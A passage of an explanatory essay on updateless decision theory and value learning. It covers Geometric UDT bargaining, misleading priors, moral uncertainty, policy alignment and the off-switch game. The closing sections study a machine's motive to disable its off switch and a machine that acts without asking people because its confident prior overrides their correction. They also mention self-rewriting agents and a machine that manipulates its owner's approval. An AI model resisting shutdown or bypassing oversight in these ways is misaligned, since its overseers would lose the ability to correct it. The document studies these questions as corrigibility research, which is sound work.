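| Always make rainbows | 0 | 150 |
| Always make puppies | 130 | 0 |

If the machine makes what people don't value, both scores now rise by 50. The product of these gains is 2500, and no mixture of policies gives a higher one, so the machine makes rainbows in puppy-world and puppies in rainbow-world.

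At even odds, plain UDT would choose the same swap. But if the prior probability of rainbows is above 9/14 (about 64%), UDT makes rainbows in both worlds and the puppy hypothesis gets nothing. The unweighted bargain keeps the swap whatever the prior. With a 90% prior on rainbows, the weighted bargain still fills puppy-world with rainbows, but makes only 54 puppies in rainbow-world and uses the remaining space for 20 rainbows. The puppy hypothesis gets a smaller share of the gains, but 54 puppies is still more than the 40 it would have had by default.

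The unweighted rule's result depends on how many times each hypothesis is listed. If the designers wrote the rainbow hypothesis nine times, in slightly different wordings, its gain would enter the product nine times and the machine would again make only 54 puppies. Under the weighted rule, splitting a hypothesis into copies doesn't change the result, because the copies' exponents add up to the original exponent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this property clone independence.

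The bargain still produces a policy that UDT could have chosen. Demski appeals to complete class theorems, which show that a Pareto-optimal policy maximises expected utility under some probabilities, though not necessarily the ones the designers believe. In the example, the swap is the best policy for any probability of rainbows between 2/7 and 9/14. A designer who believes that rainbows are 90% likely ends up with a machine that acts like a UDT agent with a near-even prior. Demski calls the designer's beliefs the "honest prior" and the probabilities the machine acts on the "fair prior". According to Demski, only the honest prior can lead the machine to ignore a hypothesis altogether.

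However, the fair prior does not always determine which policy to choose. In Demski's example, it gives rainbows a probability of 9/19, and all four policies in the fully nosy table then have the same expected value.

Whether the machine still pays in counterfactual mugging depends on how the designers split the prior. If the coin toss is an uncertain fact within a single hypothesis, the updateful default is to refuse, and a policy of paying gains $45 over it, so the machine pays. If "heads" and "tails" are separate hypotheses, paying costs the "heads" hypothesis $10, which violates the no-loss condition. The designers therefore have to divide the prior by what people might value and leave uncertainty about ordinary facts inside each hypothesis.

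### What the guarantee covers

Demski describes the default as a minimal guarantee: expected utility under the puppy hypothesis is at least as high as it would be with an updateful machine. The swap can meet this guarantee even if people really do love puppies and the machine makes them 100 rainbows and no puppies, when an updateful machine would have made 40 puppies. The guarantee holds because expected utility under the puppy hypothesis also includes the 90 puppies the machine would have made if people had loved rainbows.

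Fully nosy puppy-lovers prefer the swap, since they value 90 puppies over 40 wherever the puppies are. People who care only about their own world are also safe, provided the machine represents them correctly, because the swap would take their score from 40 to 0 and the no-loss condition rules that out. The danger arises when people care only about their own world but the machine's hypothesis is that they care about every world. They then lose all their puppies in a trade they would never have accepted. An updateful machine with the same false belief would not harm them here, because once it knows that people value puppies, it makes puppies in its own world. Ordinary evidence would do little to correct the mistake, since people's choices in their own world reveal little about how they value worlds that never came about.

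The value of the guarantee also depends on the default. Suppose the evidence is inconclusive and leaves the machine 60% confident in rainbows and 40% in puppies, with neither hypothesis nosy. An updateful maximiser compares 60% of 100 with 40% of 90 and makes only rainbows. If that is the default, the rainbow hypothesis already scores its maximum, making any puppies would lower that score, and so the bargain produces none. Demski mentions Thompson sampling as another possible default. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its updated probability and acts as if it were true, which gives it a 40% chance of acting on the puppy hypothesis. But if a faulty human model has led the machine to misread the evidence, both defaults will reflect that error.

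Demski's rule does protect a hypothesis against a low prior. When the evidence for a hypothesis becomes conclusive, it scores at least as well as it would have under an updateful agent, even if its prior was one in a million. This guarantee also rules out the arrangement with Omega, in which a loss in puppy-world produces extra rainbows in rainbow-world.

### Hypotheses that want opposite things

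The no-loss condition rules out any swap that lowers the score under even one hypothesis, which is a problem if two hypotheses are exact opposites. Suppose the swap example also includes a small probability that people hate puppies, so that every puppy in any world subtracts a point. Suppose too that the machine can make neither product in the world where this is true. The swap is now impossible, because 50 more puppies would lower the score under the puppy-hating hypothesis.

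The machine could improve on the default without making any hypothesis worse off. If it kept the total at 40 puppies but made them all in rainbow-world, where they take up less than half the room, the number of rainbows would rise from 50 to about 128. But the puppy-loving and puppy-hating hypotheses would gain nothing, so the product of the three gains would be 78 × 0 × 0 = 0, the same as for the default. Demski acknowledges that Geometric UDT is indifferent between the two, and agrees with a commenter that one pair of opposed hypotheses is enough to cause this problem. The weights don't help, because zero raised to any positive power is still zero. A hypothesis with a prior of one in a billion can therefore block the whole bargain, which is strange for a method intended to keep hypotheses from being ignored because of their low priors.

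With a tie-break, the machine could still secure the 128 rainbows by multiplying only the gains of hypotheses that can gain without a loss to any other. Partial opposition is also less harmful than exact opposition. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe a donor who is undecided between a theory that favours more births and one that favours fewer. Splitting the money equally between a fertility programme and a contraception programme is worth zero under either theory. Under both theories, though, preventing malaria is worth 3 points, against 10 for the favourite cause. If the equal split is the default, giving everything to malaria prevention yields the highest available product of gains, 3 × 3 = 9. The gain from bargaining is smaller when the theories place less value on their shared interest.

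A very broad hypothesis space is worse. If it contains the negative of every utility function in it, any policy that is better for one hypothesis is worse for another, so there are no mutual gains for a tie-break to select. Demski expects this to be common with machine learning techniques. If a model scores outcomes with adjustable numbers that can be positive or negative, reversing all the signs often gives another model of the same kind, which is then also in the hypothesis space. The machine then keeps to its default. For example, it refuses to pay Omega, because the hypothesis that people want money is matched by the hypothesis that they want to lose it.

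For such cases Demski suggests a "winning coalition". The policy would have to be Pareto optimal only for a group of hypotheses that the designers choose so that it very probably includes human values. This would restore the swap if the coalition contained the puppy-loving and rainbow-loving hypotheses and left out the puppy-hating one. But the guarantee would then cover only the coalition's members, not every hypothesis. If people do hate puppies, wherever the puppies are, the swap is a loss by their standards, because the machine's policy would make 90 puppies across the other two worlds instead of 40.

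It may also be hard to find a coalition that is probable enough. If every hypothesis is as likely as its negative, a coalition with no opposed pairs can cover at most half of the prior. So the designers need to know in advance, for example, that people are much more likely to love puppies than to hate them. They probably know many things like that, but the reason to build a value learner is to learn the less obvious parts of human values. If the designers choose members by prior probability, a true hypothesis with a low prior is again in danger. If they let the machine choose members after it has seen the evidence, it is updating, and the bargain no longer covers what it would have done in other worlds. Demski offers the coalition only as a possibility and gives no rule for choosing it.

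The weighted formula favours probable hypotheses even when the gains are below 1. The commenter who noticed the two losses objected that it favours improbable ones in this case, since 0.5 raised to the power 0.1 is 0.93, while 0.5 raised to the power 0.9 is 0.54. But a hypothesis's influence depends on how much a change in its gain changes the product. Doubling the probable hypothesis's gain multiplies the product by 2^0.9, or 1.87, while doubling the improbable one's gain multiplies it by only 1.07. These multipliers are the same whether the gains are in thousandths or in millions. The formula does fail on losses, since a negative number raised to a fractional power may not be a real number, but the no-loss condition prevents this problem too.

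### Bargains and parliaments in moral philosophy

Philosophers study a version of this problem in people. Someone may be unsure whether animal suffering matters as much as human suffering, and still has to decide what to eat. Moral theories replace the value hypotheses here, and the person's confidence in each theory replaces the prior.

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) defends the leading answer, which is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a moral theory. The person averages it over the theories, weighting each by their confidence in it, and chooses the option with the highest average, much as a value learner averages over utility functions. Both methods need a common scale, which Demski's example already assumes in using 100 for rainbows and 90 for puppies. Philosophers dispute whether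 comparing choiceworthiness across moral theories makes sense at all.

A common scale also lets a theory with enormous stakes determine the agent's choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt give the example of Heiyau, who is almost certain that insects have no feelings. She reads that about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time, more than a billion times the number of humans. Even a tiny chance that they suffer then outweighs everything else, and she devotes nearly all her time and money to a cause she thinks is almost certainly worthless. Philosophers call this fanaticism, though they disagree about whether it is a mistake.

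Nash bargaining is much less vulnerable to this problem, because rescaling a theory's utilities has no effect. If every rainbow in the swap example is worth a million points instead of one, UDT at even odds now makes rainbows everywhere. In the bargain, the product of the gains from the swap becomes 50 million times 50. The product for every other policy also grows a millionfold, so the ranking stays the same and the machine still swaps.

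Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that this protection has a gap, which they trace to the choice of default, the outcome if bargaining fails. A theory has less influence on the bargain if it rates the default as very bad. Suppose someone has 99% confidence in a theory that values option A at 1, option B at 0 and the default at −1000, and 1% confidence in a theory that values A at 0, B at 1 and the default at −1. The weighted bargain chooses B, because choosing A instead would raise the likely theory's gain over the default by only 0.1%, from 1000 to 1001, and would halve the unlikely theory's gain from 2 to 1.

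Bargaining does respond to stakes in the sense of how much one decision matters, according to a theory, compared with others. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must choose between killing one person and letting two die, and also between giving money to homeless people and giving it to reduce the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between utilitarianism, on which the choice about money matters most, and common-sense morality, on which not killing matters most. If she treats the two choices as one bargain, she follows each theory on the choice it ranks as more important, so she kills nobody and gives the money to reduce extinction risk. If she bargains over them separately, there is nothing to trade, and the method has her toss a coin for each.

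Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining, because nobody can consider all the decisions of a lifetime at once and any smaller grouping looks arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the right grouping is the set of plans a person can decide on now, which would include Jenny's two choices. Geometric UDT avoids this problem in theory, because it bargains once over a complete policy covering every possible observation. But no machine could examine all those policies, and one that bargained over issues separately would miss some of the trades.

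Another objection is that Nash bargaining can treat splitting a charity budget between two causes as no better than tossing a coin for the whole budget. If the value of each donation rises in proportion to its size, both options give each theory the same expected value. Most people who want to split their donations would not accept the coin toss as an equal substitute. Similarly, a machine using the rule could rate a gamble that gives the whole universe to either puppies or rainbows as highly as a universe shared by both.

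In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred one form of maximising expected choiceworthiness to bargaining. In the version published in 2024, they call it an open question which is better.

The parliamentary approach is related to bargaining but less formal. Bostrom (2009) introduced it as a kind of metaphor, and Newberry and Ord (2021) worked out a more definite version in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the person's confidence in it. The delegates negotiate believing that a lottery will decide, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to offer concessions to small groups. In fact, the option with the most votes wins, so the person never has to act on an unlucky draw.

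In Newberry and Ord's example, a diner named Kira can order pork pie, linguine with clams, or lentil curry. Under her favourite theory, in which she has 40% confidence, only human welfare matters and she should order the pie. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably settle on the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it, and that maximising expected choiceworthiness would probably give the same answer. They can't calculate the parliament's result because the approach has no formula for how the delegates negotiate.

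A theory doesn't get more delegates in this parliament for assigning higher stakes to a decision, so fanaticism is less of a problem. But with three equally likely theories, the parliament may inconsistently rank A above B, B above C and C above A. Newberry and Ord also admit that a series of separate votes can lead to a combination of decisions that every theory ranks below another available combination. They regard this as nearly unavoidable for any method that avoids fanaticism.

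The case for accepting that drawback is stronger for an updateless machine than for a person. A fully nosy hypothesis with a prior of one in a million might assign a billion points to a particular product in every world. This would add 1000 points to the expected value of making that product in each world, more than enough to outweigh the puppies and rainbows. A person could drop the hypothesis once the evidence had refuted it, but UDT would keep acting on it. Under Geometric UDT, the billion points give the hypothesis no extra influence, although it can still veto any deal.

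## When the prior is wrong and the agent does not update

An updateless machine can also go wrong because of its prior, even if its goal is exactly right. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case in which people have found the correct human utility function and can build a working UDT machine around it, but must still choose its prior. The natural choice is their own, because the machine would then make only those trade-offs between possible worlds that they would accept themselves. But people can't write their own prior down. Suppose they have narrowed it to two candidates, P₁ and P₂, and the machine is clever enough to find out which is theirs. By the standards of P₁, giving P₂ even 50% weight would be catastrophic. If P₁ turns out to be theirs, they will want the machine to drop P₂ altogether.

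UDT may not drop it. If the candidates don't interact, UDT will choose a policy of following whichever one it discovers to be right. The problem arises if P₂ includes a world where the payoff depends on what the machine does after discovering that P₁ is right. P₂ is then the equivalent, for beliefs, of a nosy value hypothesis.

For example, suppose the machine gives each candidate a 50% chance. According to P₁, Earth is the only possible world. P₂ gives a 50% chance to a second world, whose rulers reward the machine if its policy is to neglect people on Earth even after discovering that P₁ is right. Helping people after that discovery is worth 100, and neglecting them is worth nothing. Under the machine's prior, a policy of helping adds 50 to the expected value, and a policy of neglect adds a quarter of the reward. If the reward is above 200, the machine neglects people even after it discovers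 that P₁ is right and that the second world therefore has no chance of being real.

### Lizard worlds

In Demski's example, an agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of finding itself in Lizard World and a 50% chance of finding itself on Earth. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and reward any agent whose policy matches what an updateful agent would do. If the reward is big enough, UDT will refuse to pay Omega on Earth. In the $10 and $100 version of counterfactual mugging, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45 before the coin is flipped, so at even odds any reward above $45 is enough. If the prior probability of Lizard World is one in a million, the reward has to be about $45 million. The agent on Earth can see that there are no lizards, but it still refuses to pay because UDT chooses its policy using the prior.

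The common claim that UDT pays in counterfactual mugging assumes, as Demski points out, that nothing else in the prior bears on the choice. A realistic agent has to learn what problem it faces, and for this it needs a broad prior, such as the Solomonoff distribution, which gives some probability to every computable world. A prior that broad includes many lizards that could bear on the choice.

Wei Dai, who invented UDT, objected that any Bayesian has this problem. An updateful agent might start out nearly convinced that a God who never interferes in the world will reward it after death for not eating apples, and so never eat one. A reasonable prior would make such gods improbable, and Dai thought that working out what is reasonable was a philosophical problem that had little to do with learning.

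Demski replied that UDT has both the problem with gods and the problem with lizards. The designers of an updateful agent have some defences: evidence can lower the probability of a strange hypothesis, a prior that favours simplicity penalises elaborate gods, and people can correct the agent's estimates of value directly. Evidence and corrections don't change the prior weights that UDT uses. Demski also doubts that simplicity would rule out the lizards, since lizards who reward behaviour in many worlds don't need a description that singles out Earth.

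Evidence is a weak defence against Dai's God, because the agent would see exactly the same things if there were no God. But an updateful agent can rule out Lizard World after one look at Earth.

Another commenter noted that lizards who reward an action matter only if they outweigh the anti-lizards who punish it. Demski admitted overstating the case, though it would be quite a coincidence if all the lizards cancelled out. The revised claim was that, unless someone designs the prior to prevent it, UDT will probably face many situations where other possibilities influence it more than what it knows about its actual situation. That is still a serious problem for anyone who wants a machine to respond to the people it is dealing with.

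### When an updateless agent acts on evidence

UDT does act on some evidence, and Demski and colleagues use a version of counterfactual mugging to work out which evidence. Omega uses a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and flips it several times as a demonstration before the toss that counts. On that toss the coin lands heads, and Omega asks for $10. As before, an agent that would have paid on heads can get $100 on tails.

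In one version, Omega predicts what the agent would do after exactly the demonstration it has just seen. Let h be the probability of heads, given that demonstration. Paying is the better policy when

100 × (1 − h) > 10 × h, which means h < 10/11

After n heads in a row, the probability of another is (n + 1)/(n + 2). UDT therefore pays after eight heads, is indifferent after nine, and refuses after ten.

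In the other version, Omega considers every demonstration the agent might have seen, and gives it the $100 with a probability equal to its overall chance of paying. UDT pays even after a hundred heads in a row, because refusing then would reduce its chance of winning when the flips came out differently. It treats the coin as fair, since the coin's bias is fair on average. So UDT acts on the demonstration flips only if Omega's prediction takes them into account.

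According to Demski and colleagues, UDT behaves updatefully unless it thinks it has a good reason not to, such as an effect on branches where it sees something else. An imaginary opponent in Demski's 2024 essay uses this point to defend UDT, arguing that if the agent departs from what looks best in its current branch, it must have a good reason. Demski answers that such a reason is only as good as the prior it comes from. Decision theorists usually stipulate that the coin is fair, but an agent with a broad prior has no such assurance.

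### What updating costs

An updateful agent has problems too. It loses out in counterfactual mugging, and it can't credibly threaten to do something that would leave it worse off, because when the time comes it will see no point in doing it. This gives it another motive to rewrite itself. In 2024 Demski knew of no proof that UDT is free of such motives, but Demski and colleagues published three theorems to that effect in 2025.

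The first is about UDT 1.1, which chooses its whole policy at once. It assumes that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behavior. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another produces the same behavior without the rewriting. The two are equally good, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't foresee.

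The other two theorems are about UDT 1.0, which can coordinate its separate choices poorly. The second theorem assumes this doesn't happen, which comes close to assuming that the agent's decisions are good.

The third theorem is more realistic because the agent knows only that its later self will follow UDT 1.0, not what that self will do. But its other assumptions are stronger. Each act of self-modification can change only one response and can't trigger further modifications. The agent's best choice in one situation must not depend on its choice in another. The agent must also expect its later choice to turn out as well as if it already knew what the choice would be. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it.

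None of these theorems requires a good prior, so a proof that an agent trusts itself gives other people no reason to trust it. For example, the UDT machine that fills puppy-world with rainbows meets the conditions of the first theorem, so it expects no gain from becoming a machine that learns.

The assumption that only outward behaviour matters also faces an objection from evidential decision theory, in which an agent treats its own decision as evidence about what similar agents will decide. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* argues that if such an agent rewrites itself, the new version will try to benefit agents whose decisions were correlated with the original's, and disregard correlations it has acquired since.

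A commenter extended this to updateless agents. Someone programming an AI today probably decides much as other humans and other evolved species would. A superintelligence facing the same choice a thousand years later probably decides as other superintelligences would. The programmer may therefore prefer to fix the choice now, so that it isn't influenced by the machine's correlations with other superintelligences. Demski accepted that the theorems have to assume these differences away, which he called a big assumption, but thought that UDT survives in spirit. The commenter wouldn't want to rely on it in practice. That caution seems right, because the designers of a value learner are in much the same position as the programmer.

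### Updating late, or only on some things

In a 2024 essay, Demski looks for a compromise and motivates it with a repeated mugging. Every week, Omega returns and asks for another $100 on the basis of the same coin toss. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have paid $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have given up the money. UDT pays forever. Demski expected readers to feel foolish by the hundredth week, but Dai was happy to keep paying, and Demski later conceded that the story persuades only people who already share the intuition.

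The proposed compromise, Eventual Learning, has the agent follow UDT with a prior updated on everything it observed up to some earlier date, which keeps moving forward. With a delay of one year, the agent pays Omega for a year and then stops, and after a year on Earth it no longer cares about lizards. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent keeps paying, because it never has to decide about a coin it saw land more than a year ago. Demski uses Eventual Learning to show what UDT lacks and doesn't claim that every rational agent must satisfy it.

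Bargaining gives another reason to pay only sometimes. In a toy example from Demski, the agent has $500, Omega will call five times, and the agent maximises the product of its final amounts in the two branches. Paying twice leaves $300 in one branch and $20,500 in the other, a product of 6.15 million. Paying three times gives 6.1 million, and paying every time gives zero.

Martín Soto, who has worked on these problems with Demski, thinks that no compromise can succeed in general. Information helps an agent do well in the world it is in, but once its actions depend on that information, it can no longer coordinate with its counterparts in other branches, and opponents may be able to exploit the dependence. The agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

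Demski answered that an agent facing many similar problems can update in some and not in others, and so get some of the benefits of each. Soto agreed, but said that in any single problem the agent must still choose between them. Soto would rather study which updates are safe for agents with our priors in our environment. Demski still hopes for general principles, since simplified theories often still hold when their assumptions become more realistic. They disagree partly about what counts as a solution. Soto is right that no rule is best under every prior, but a designer may be content with a rule that fails rarely and does little harm when it fails.

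Vanessa Kosoy also holds that an agent can't both learn and remain perfectly updateless, and proposes an agent that is updateless about physics but learns about logic. It would keep paying Omega over a coin toss, but if Omega used an unknown digit of π instead, it would stop paying at some point after working out the digit. Kosoy believes a formal version of this implies something like Eventual Learning, but has not yet proved it. The division seems unsuited to value learning, because whether people love puppies or rainbows is mostly a fact about the physical world, and an agent of this kind could still ignore what it sees.

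### Open-minded updatelessness

A prior can also be bad because it leaves out a relevant possibility that the agent never thought of. Macé, Clifton and Kollin discuss this problem in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023). They worry about commitment races, in which each side in a negotiation gains by committing first, because an early AI system might rush into a commitment before thinking of the considerations that should have decided the matter.

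They propose that whenever an agent conceives of a new possibility, it should replace its prior with the one it now thinks it should have started with. It then follows the policy that looks best under that prior, among those consistent with what it has already done. A closed-minded updateless agent, by contrast, sticks to its original plan.

Their example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. Alice's opponent is a predictor who foresees her policy perfectly and moves first. Alice gets 0 if she dares and the predictor swerves, −1 if she swerves and the predictor dares, and −10 if both dare and crash. She plans to dare whatever happens, because a normal predictor will foresee this and swerve. She has never considered that some predictors might be "crazy" and dare regardless.

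The predictor dares, which by Alice's prior was impossible, and it now occurs to her that she may be facing a crazy one. A closed-minded Alice dares anyway. An open-minded Alice asks what probability, p, she should have given to crazy predictors at the outset, and compares two policies:

always dare = −10p

swerve if the predictor dares = −1

She swerves if p is above 1/10. If she thinks she should have considered the two types equally likely, daring is worth −5, so she swerves.

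If she settles on 5%, daring is worth −0.5, so she dares. An updateful Alice, who conditions on evidence, would reason that the predictor has already dared and that her only options are −1 and −10. She would swerve whatever the value of p, and every normal predictor would exploit this by daring. The open-minded Alice uses the predictor's move only as a reminder of something she had overlooked. She doesn't treat it as evidence about which type she is facing, even though a normal predictor would have foreseen her daring and swerved, so this one must be crazy. She accepts the crash because the same policy makes the predictor swerve in the other 95% of cases.

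Macé and colleagues acknowledge that others can exploit an open-minded agent. If p is 50%, a normal predictor can dare in order to make Alice think of crazy predictors, and she will swerve. They consider an agent that refuses to revise its plan whenever revising would let others exploit it in this way. But that agent would dare here, even though daring has an expected value of −5 under a prior it now endorses. They prefer the agent that others can sometimes exploit.

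The writer who first described commitment races objected that agents would instead race to behave crazily, so that others would have to take that possibility into account. The reply was that if Alice had known about crazy predictors from the beginning, she would have chosen to swerve then too, and normal predictors would still have exploited her. The reply is correct as long as Alice's new prior is the one she would have chosen in advance. But an opponent who could frighten her into raising p from 5% to 50% would gain an advantage it would not have had if she had been fully aware from the beginning.

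This kind of open-mindedness addresses only one of the two ways a value learner can fail, which is when the true value hypothesis is missing from its prior. A machine that thinks of the hypothesis later can write it into a new prior, which Bayes' rule would never allow (though Macé and colleagues leave open whether agents should be open-minded about values at all). This doesn't help when the hypothesis is already in the prior but the machine ignores it. The rainbow machine had the puppy hypothesis in its prior from the start, so meeting people who love puppies gives it no new idea and no occasion to revise, and the same is true of lizards in a broad prior.

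Demski therefore extends the idea to changes of mind about which prior is right, treating people, like the machine, as still finding that out. This would cover the case of P₁ and P₂, but it blurs the line between revising a prior and updating it. LessWrong's topic page *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski last edited in May 2026, defines the aim loosely, as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. The page lists only three essays, the newest being *Geometric UDT* from November 2025.

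### What can justify a new prior

Alice's choice depends on whether p is 5% or 50%, and Macé and colleagues leave open how to set it. Philosophers study the same question under the name of awareness growth. Their most popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, preserves the ratios between the probabilities of the possibilities a person already knew about, but it does not determine how much probability a new possibility should get. Alice previously knew of only one type of predictor, so the rule is consistent with any value of p.

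The rule can also give the wrong answer. *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?* (Pettigrew, 2022) retells an example from Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob, a tenant, and hear someone singing in the shower. You think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. Then it occurs to you that there may be a second tenant. Until now, "it's Bob" and "it's a tenant" had the same probability. If you keep them equal, you must give zero probability to the singer being the second tenant.

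Pettigrew takes six standard arguments for updating by Bayes' rule and applies each to awareness growth. All six support the same rule for new evidence, but they support three different rules for awareness growth. One permits anything, another places weak limits on a person's plans for revising, and the third is implausibly strict. Pettigrew concludes that a prior has authority only while the person continues to see the world through it. People often abandon a prior when they realise that they would have started with a different one had they known more. They are then free to choose a new prior and condition it on all their evidence. The effects are usually local. Someone who discovers a new political category may rethink a friend's politics but has no reason to rethink the number of white rhinos.

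An argument about betting can show that the old probabilities were faulty. Suppose you believe that Jan is a liberal, a centrist or a conservative, with a probability of a third for each. You will pay £1 for a bet on each possibility that returns £3 if it wins. If you make all three bets, you break even if Jan is any of these, but lose £3 if she turns out to be a leftist, which you hadn't considered. So the new possibility must get some probability, but the argument doesn't determine how much.

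A machine that rewrites its prior thus needs principles that rationality alone doesn't supply. Macé and colleagues mention treating all possibilities as equally likely, favouring simple ones, and thinking about what sort of process would produce a given opponent. Treating possibilities as equally likely gives different results depending on how the machine divides them up. If "liberal" covers two distinct positions, the probability that Jan is a liberal rises from a third to a half. Some philosophers hold that each body of evidence supports exactly one set of probabilities. That would settle which prior to use, but they don't agree on how to find those probabilities.

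An agent can also prepare for discoveries it can't foresee. London and Mohseni describe a catch-all option that stands for every action the agent hasn't yet thought of, which it can later split into specific ones. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that knows it is missing something but not what. The agent estimates how likely each action is to surprise it and the value of a discovery that would overturn its world view. These methods could make an agent more cautious about early commitments. But once a specific possibility has turned up, the agent still has to decide how probable that possibility should have been.

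### The right values with the wrong beliefs

A machine could have the correct utility function, and a prior that is perfectly sensible for a machine, and still do things that people would object to. Demski argued this in *Policy Alignment* (2018). A value learner in the usual sense maximises people's utility function according to its own beliefs. Demski's alternative maximises it according to theirs:

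best action = argmaxₐ E_H[ U_H | the machine does a after observing e ]

Here U_H is the human utility function, and E_H is the expected value under the human's probabilities. In Demski's comparison to UDT, a policy-aligned machine avoids conflict with people because it judges every action from their point of view, just as a UDT agent avoids conflict with its later self.

In one of Demski's examples, the machine starts with a million digits of π in memory, while the person it serves knows fewer than a hundred. Omega offers a counterfactual mugging based on a digit that only the machine knows. The machine refuses to pay because, by its prior, there is nothing to gain, but the person would have wanted it to pay. In another example, the machine has the broad Solomonoff prior and agrees to optimise alien values on Earth in return for favours to humanity in a more probable universe. In the last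 example, which involves no strange predictors, the machine is confident that a plan will turn out well, people are confident it will be a disaster, and there is no time to find out who is right. A value learner would carry out the plan, whereas a policy-aligned machine would not.

With policy alignment, the machine also wouldn't have to separate people's beliefs from their values, which can't be done from their choices alone. Someone who ignores all evidence that love isn't real may be certain that it is, or may not care what happens if it isn't. Both would lead to the same behaviour, and a machine that adopts the person's probabilities and utilities together doesn't need to determine which explanation is correct.

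A critic replied that a machine that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner doesn't know this and would rather it didn't. Demski answered that this depends on whether the owner trusts the machine's beliefs about lotteries. If she does, she will approve of a policy of buying tickets when it is confident. If she has good reason to think it tends to be deluded about lotteries, she won't want it to act on those beliefs, and she may be unable to tell a justified certainty from a delusion. The critic agreed that this was a sensible way to build a machine in practice, but saw it as a way to cope with unreliable machines and did not think it showed a flaw in the goal of maximising the right utility function.

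Demski argues that such a machine could know better than its owner, because it can search for plans that she would never have found and rely on any source of beliefs that she trusts more than herself. It could also explain its reasoning until she agrees, but the critic pointed out that its target would then be something it can manipulate.

Dai argued that people are so confused about what their probabilities should be that those probabilities may not be worth preserving, and that if there is an objectively correct prior, a machine should use its greater intelligence to find it. Demski accepted policy alignment only as far as UDT itself, "which is not entirely", because both lock in a prior that may not deserve to be locked in. Another commenter said that, if forced to choose now, they would build a machine that maximises people's utility according to its own beliefs, but asks those people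 for clarification whenever its choice is too far from what they would approve.

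## The off-switch game with a wrong model of human values

A machine that asks people before it acts is safer only if it has a reason to ask and to accept the answer. Value learning seems to give it one, because a machine that is unsure what people want learns something whenever a person stops it. The standard way to study this is an *assistance game*, in which a human and a machine share one reward function but only the human knows it at the start. The machine learns about the reward function from what the human does.

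*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to study when a machine would leave its off switch alone. A machine with almost any goal has some motive to disable the switch, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. Uncertainty about the goal can remove this motive, but only if the machine's beliefs about the human are good enough.

### Why an uncertain machine waits

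The machine has a plan but does not know its value to the human. It can carry out the plan without consulting the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can announce the plan and wait for the human to let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the machine thinks the plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 2 (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If the machine waits for a human who never makes mistakes, a good plan goes ahead and a bad one doesn't, so waiting is worth 6. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, waiting is worth

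0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

which is more than 2 when e is below 0.4.

The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumes a rational human, who allows the plan if its value is zero or more and otherwise stops it. Waiting is then never worse than the machine's other options, and it is strictly better if the machine gives some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad. This is related to Good's result about free information, since the machine learns from the human's decision, for free, whether the plan is good. The theorem also assumes that the human and the machine want the same thing and play only once, that asking is free, and that the machine's prior matches the true distribution of human values.

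The assumption about the prior matters little while the human is infallible, because a machine with a mistaken prior would still wait, expecting the human to correct it. The prior becomes important once the machine allows for human error. If p is the probability that the plan is good, and p is above one half, the machine in the example waits only when e is below 1 − p. Since 1 − p is the chance that acting would be a mistake, the machine defers only to a human it thinks errs less often than it does.

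Suppose the machine is wrongly 99% sure that its plan is good, and the human errs 5% of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it acts. If the true probability is still 0.6, acting is worth 2 and waiting 5.5. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the machine does for any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics.

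Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't think a machine should always defer to a human. Their example is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. Designers also can't make a machine safe just by making it more uncertain about human values. In their calculations, the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from.

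Designers could instead make the machine believe that people never err, so that it always defers. But *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that if a person approves a plan without noticing its harmful side effects, the machine will take the approval as proof that the plan is good and carry that false conclusion into later decisions.

The essay also considers a game of 100 rounds. If the human tells the machine to switch off after its first proposal, the machine has a reason to stay on, sit out that round and propose something else in the next. The essay fixes this by giving the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects a plan without ending the game.

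The problem is harder when asking itself reduces the payoff. If asking reduces it by c, waiting in the example is worth 6 − 10e − c, and the machine stops asking once 10e + c is above 4. That is sensible for a household robot that would otherwise ask permission to pick up each mug. But it means the machine decides which actions to ask about using the prior that may be wrong.

### Values that depend on something the machine leaves out

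*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) uses simulations to test how a wrong model of human values affects a robot's obedience. A human gives the robot a series of orders, and the robot decides whether to follow each one. Each round has ten possible actions, each described by ten numbers called features. The human's values are represented by ten weights, one for how much each feature matters to her. She tends to order the better actions but sometimes makes mistakes, mostly when actions are similar in value. The robot finds the weights that make her past orders most probable, then takes the best action according to those weights, whether or not she ordered it.

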